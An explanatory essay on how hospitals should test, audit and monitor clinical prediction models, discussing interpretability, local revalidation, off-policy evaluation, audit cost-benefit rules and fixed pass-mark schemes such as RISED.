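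Hospitals could bear the cost of independent review more easily if they shared it. One central review could examine what is the same everywhere, such as how the developer defined the outcome and whether the inputs include treatment. Hospitals would still need local tests, given how much the AUC varied even within one network, but these would cost less if each hospital only had to check its own data feed and threshold.

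Independent testing can reveal failures that no one foresaw, so it is useful even if outsiders are no better than developers at foreseeing them. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on patients Epic had not used, with a definition of sepsis Epic had not chosen. If they had accepted Epic's data and definition, they would probably have found an AUC of about 0.8 and approved the model. Reviewers who only read the developer's application are in roughly the same position, because they rely on the developer's data and definitions.

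Outside reviewers might not have caught the asthma error either, because the pneumonia records would have misled them too. Someone on the team would have had to ask how hospitals treated patients with asthma. An intensive care doctor might well have asked this, which is a reason to include one among the reviewers.

Reviewers with no stake in the release matter most when the evidence is open to interpretation. A developer's figures can come out too high without anyone being dishonest. Singh accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms, and there are several defensible ways to define when sepsis begins. A developer with a product to sell may use a convenient definition without noticing that there were others to choose from.

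## How much testing is enough

Even an independent reviewer has to decide when to stop testing, and researchers disagree about when that is. Some would not let doctors rely on a model for serious decisions until people can understand how it works. Others are satisfied once a trial has shown that the model helps patients, even if no one understands it. A third group doubts that testing is ever finished, and wants hospitals to release models for limited use and keep checking them.

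### Understanding or demonstrated benefit

The case for readable models starts from the fact that a test score reveals little about what a model has learned. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the pneumonia network's high accuracy on test patients did not make the researchers confident in it. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) gives a reason that applies beyond the asthma example. Most datasets contain unexpected traps, and using data for a purpose it was not designed for is always risky.

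People can at least inspect a readable model for hidden confounders. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a history of heart disease was another condition that appeared to make pneumonia less deadly. He also warns that jumps in a curve at round numbers almost always come from human habits or policies.

A stricter version of this view rules out unreadable models for high-stakes decisions even if they come with an explanation. An explanation that doesn't always match the network is wrong about some patients, and if it did always match, the hospital could use it instead of the network. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' understanding of a model and make doctor and model more accurate together. That may well be true in daily use, but someone looking for an unknown fault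 needs to know what the model does with unusual patients, and an approximation may be wrong about those patients.

Critics of the whole requirement point to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

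Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, uses the term reliabilism for the view that models should be judged by the same kind of evidence as other medical interventions. Its supporters would accept a model nobody understands if it is reliable and benefits patients.

This is more demanding than it may sound, because the evidence has to match the use. *AI as an intervention* gives the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an ECG, a cheap electrical recording of the heart. Confirming the disease takes an ultrasound scan, so developers can test the model only on patients whose doctors ordered one. Suppose it detects 80% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If 30% of the scanned patients are ill, 77% of its alarms are right. If the hospital then runs it on everyone who has an ECG, and 3% of them are ill, only 20% are. (The percentages are invented.)

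Researchers can sometimes estimate a model's effect on patients from past records before they run a trial, which is called off-policy evaluation. One common version counts only the patients whose doctors happened to do what the model would have advised, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[T_i = d(x_i)]}{P(T_i \mid x_i)}\, Y_i$$

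Here $T_i$ is the treatment patient $i$ received, $d(x_i)$ is the treatment the model's output suggests, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient died. If doctors sent home one asthmatic in 20, each asthmatic sent home counts as 20 patients. The result estimates what the death rate would be if the hospital followed the model, provided the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and survival.

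Grote objects that trial results carry over to new patients less well for models than for drugs. He prefers readable models but concedes that very simple ones may not be feasible. He therefore defends networks with some readable parts, such as one that examines mammograms by comparing cases as radiologists do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplained models that act on their own, but not against all those that a doctor might use.

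### Checks that have to be repeated

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model's performance varies because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. One model of covid-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had an average AUC of 0.77. At a new hospital, the AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths from a quarter to almost twice what the model predicted.

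Measurements can differ for basic reasons. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% across clinicians. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked about it more thoroughly than others.

A hospital that watches only a model's AUC can miss changes over time. Researchers checked EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations performed in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted that 7.6% would die, and 2.8% did. The AUC showed no steady decline.

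Van Calster and colleagues want more validation studies across many places, followed by a local study before each hospital starts using a model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would make the local study the main test. A hospital would try the model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it using data from the silent run, and revalidate it at intervals after release. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities.

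A hospital should care most about its own patients. But studies across many hospitals show how much a model's performance varies between them, which no single hospital can learn from its own data. A small hospital may also have little other evidence.

### What each approach would have caught

Requiring a readable model would have had the same result as in the 1990s, when researchers found the asthma error and kept the pneumonia network out of use. Readable models were less useful for finding errors that nobody suspected, such as the misleading effects for lung disease and chest pain that researchers noticed only in 2015.

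Those effects at least pointed in the wrong direction, which prompts a reader to investigate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients with kidney failure face a 30% risk of death at home, but past treatment cut it to 15%, so the model predicts 15%. The average patient's risk is about 10%, so the model correctly shows kidney failure as dangerous. A doctor reading the curve would see nothing odd, even though the model gives these patients half their true risk at home.

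Requiring evidence that the model benefited patients would have revealed a problem before anyone thought of asthma. Every patient in the real records was in hospital, so the estimated chance of being treated at home was zero and off-policy evaluation would have been impossible. The researchers would have needed a trial. In the invented trial described earlier, a hospital that looked only at total deaths would have released the model. Counting deaths separately for each recorded illness could have revealed the asthma error or one nobody suspected, but only after patients had died from it.

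The model would have passed local validation before release at any hospital that put its asthmatics in intensive care. Checks after release would have found the error, but how soon depends on which patients the hospital tracked. In the invented example, the model predicts 190 deaths among the first 2,000 patients, and about 220 occur. Chance typically moves such a total by about 13 in either direction, so the 30 extra deaths would probably stand out. If the hospital tracked asthmatics separately, the first 20 of them could be enough to reveal the error. The model predicts one death among them and about four occur, and four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time if the model were right.

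A hospital can use more than one approach. Reading the pneumonia model harmed nobody and took far less time than a trial, so it makes sense to read a model first, and to use trials and monitoring to catch errors that look plausible to a reader.

### Whether another audit is worth the delay

All of this takes time, and if the model works, some patients will die waiting for it. One way to decide is to keep testing while the harm that the next test is expected to avert exceeds the harm from the delay:

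$$p \times D > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the test finds a serious flaw, $D$ is the number of deaths the flaw would cause after release, and $C$ is the number of deaths waiting would cause.

In this invented example, an audit takes three months, and three people die because of the delay. The model may have a flaw that would kill 40 people if nobody found it, or 10 if the hospital monitored the model well enough to stop using it early.

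| | Chance of finding the flaw | Deaths if missed | Expected deaths averted | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 20% | 40 | 8 | 3 |
| Second audit, after a clean first one | 5% | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| First audit, if monitoring is good | 20% | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The hospital should release the model straight away if it has good monitoring, but if it has none, it should run one audit first and release the model if the audit finds nothing.

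A clean audit is evidence that a model doesn't have the flaw, so a second audit is less likely to find it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model has the flaw, and an audit finds it 80% of the time if it is there. Of every 100 such models, 25 would have the flaw, and the first audit would find it in 20. Of the 80 models that came through clean, five (about 6%) would still have it. A second audit with the same detection rate would find it in four of those five, so the chance of finding the flaw drops from 20% in the first audit to 5% in the second.

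### Where the rule is weak

Nobody knows whether the chance is really 20%. Good–Turing estimation can help predict how often new types of error will appear, but not how many people they will kill. It is easier to work out the lowest chance of finding the flaw that would make the audit worthwhile, which here is 3 in 40, or 7.5%. A team can be unsure whether the chance is 15% or 30% and still agree that it is above 7.5%.

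This does not help much with rare disasters, because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. If a flaw would kill 1,000 people, a 1% chance of finding it is worth ten expected lives, more than the first audit in the table, but a 0.1% chance is worth only one.

The number of lives lost to delay is uncertain too, because the estimate assumes that the model works. If there is only a 50% chance that it saves anyone, the expected loss from waiting three months is 1.5 lives instead of three, and the second audit becomes worthwhile. Developers have a reason to assume that their model is useful and that a flaw is unlikely, so outsiders should settle these numbers before the audit begins.

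The rule also adds up deaths regardless of which patients die. Suppose asthmatics are a tenth of the patients and all 40 deaths would be among them. If the deaths caused by waiting are spread evenly across patients, the second audit averts an expected two deaths among asthmatics, while the delay causes 0.3. Among the other patients, the delay causes 2.7 deaths and the audit averts none. The hospital should therefore release the model for the other patients and keep auditing it for asthmatics, though the combined total would have led it to release the model for everyone.

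This works only when the hospital knows which group is at risk. If the subgroup is hidden, the hospital cannot tell who would benefit from a release and who would be harmed.

### When monitoring gives the wrong answer

The decision in the table depends on whether the hospital really has good monitoring. To limit the toll to 10 deaths instead of 40, staff have to notice the flaw and stop using the model by the tenth death. In the pneumonia example, a hospital that tracked asthmatics separately could have had a warning after about three extra deaths, while one that tracked only total deaths would have needed about 30.

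Monitoring is harder still when a model helps doctors prevent the events it predicts, because the model then appears to overestimate risk. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat all of them, and 15 have heart attacks instead of 30.

The original model was right, and correcting it would be dangerous. If the hospital refits it to the new records without accounting for the treatment, the updated model will predict a 15% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only people above 20%, they will stop treating these patients, and 30 in every 100 will have heart attacks again.

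To avoid this mistake, a hospital needs to record what doctors did after each warning, and preferably have a comparison group of patients. *AI as an intervention* recommends monitoring the model's effect on patients' outcomes as well as its accuracy, and suggests that safe forms of micro-randomisation may be needed. This means a computer repeatedly randomises whether to take a small action, such as showing a particular alert. Comparing outcomes with and without the alert gives a direct estimate of its effect. Randomly hiding a warning that doctors already trust would be hard to justify, but a hospital could randomise borderline alerts.

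El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence from live monitoring, and what they found came mostly from high-income settings and leaned towards radiology. They also found that monitoring was more useful when a hospital had arranged in advance how to act on the results. A hospital that has never tested whether its monitoring would catch a fault should not assume that the monitoring will keep the toll to 10.

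### Fixed thresholds for release

A hospital could set a pass mark instead of estimating deaths. But Van Calster and colleagues say there is no scientific basis for the AUC cut-offs, such as 0.7 or 0.8, that journals and developers sometimes treat as proof that a model is valid.

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) proposes a more elaborate set of pass marks. One check adds a little noise to the inputs, or makes other small changes that should not matter, and counts how many decisions change. Another compares the AUC in the best and worst groups of patients. A third moves the decision threshold between 10% and 90% and counts how many patients are classified differently than at 50%. There is also a speed test, which every model passed.

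For the first three checks, the model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval includes the limit, the verdict is inconclusive. Bellibatlu applied the checks to models built on three real datasets.

| | Heart disease (61 test patients) | Diabetes (19,899 hospital stays) | US health survey (1,950 people) |
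|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Decisions changed by small input changes (limit 5%) | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.04%, pass | 1.1%, pass |
| AUC gap between groups (limit 0.05) | 0.12, inconclusive | 0.26, fail | 0.33, fail |
| Patients reclassified as the threshold moves (limit 10%) | 34.4%, fail | 49.1%, fail | 22.5%, fail |

The threshold check is the least convincing. Every model Bellibatlu tested failed it, including three on artificial data with AUCs of about 0.96. A useful model should spread patients across a range of risks, so moving the threshold from 50% to 10% ought to reclassify many of them, and any hospital making such a large change would expect that.

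The diabetes model's excellent result on small input changes may also be weak evidence that it is stable. It predicts readmission within 30 days, which is uncommon, so it probably gave very few patients a risk near 50%. Small changes would then flip few decisions even if the risk estimates were unstable.

The gap between groups matters, but it grows with the number of groups. If a model had the same true AUC in ten groups, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.03, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would average about 0.09, well over the limit. In the health survey, one group had about 14 people in the test set. If 7.5% of them had the outcome, as in the whole survey, that would be about one person, too few for a meaningful AUC. Bellibatlu says the model would still fail without the smallest groups, but bases this on an interval that appears to include them.

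The check on input changes did show one clear advantage over the AUC. On the artificial data, three kinds of model had almost the same AUC, but small input changes flipped 6.4% of one model's decisions, compared with 1.9% and 2.7% for the other two, a difference that would matter to a developer choosing between them.

Bellibatlu acknowledges that the limits come from convention and judgement, and that no published evidence links a 5% flip rate to harm. A fixed limit is also the same for a model that schedules appointments as for one that decides who goes to intensive care. Its advantage is that a developer cannot change it after seeing the results. A hospital could keep that advantage by setting its own limits in advance and making them stricter where a mistake could kill a patient.

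None of these pass marks would have caught the asthma error, because they compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Bellibatlu's remaining check comes closer by comparing the model's scores with a separate measure of how much care patients need, such as a nurse's assessment. A nurse would probably have rated many asthmatics with pneumonia as seriously ill, so their low risk scores would have looked strange. But Bellibatlu does not count this check towards a pass or fail, because the result depended heavily on which measure of need he used.

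### What to do with an inconclusive result

The usual response to an inconclusive result should be to collect more data. The amount needed depends on how close the model is to the limit. If small changes really flip 2% of decisions, about 330 patients give an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%. If they flip 4%, the same chance requires about 3,500. Both figures treat each patient as a single yes-or-no result. Bellibatlu estimates that about 1,500 patients are enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, but that number looks too low by the same calculation.

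In Bellibatlu's scheme, even a full pass qualifies a model only for a silent trial. Since a silent trial doesn't affect anyone's care, an inconclusive result is a poor reason to refuse one, and the trial may be the easiest way to get the missing data. But when the decision is whether to show the model's output to doctors, an inconclusive result on a serious risk should count as not passing.

The hospital also has to decide in advance how many times it will look at the results. A model exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test by mistake. If the developer keeps adding patients and tests the model after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 7%. An inconclusive result can also easily be treated as a failure. Bellibatlu reports the same AUC gap of 0.059 as inconclusive in one table and as a failure in another.

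A hospital may never have enough patients from a rare group to judge how well the model works for them. It can pool its data with other hospitals, or exclude the group from the model's intended use and let doctors keep deciding without the model.
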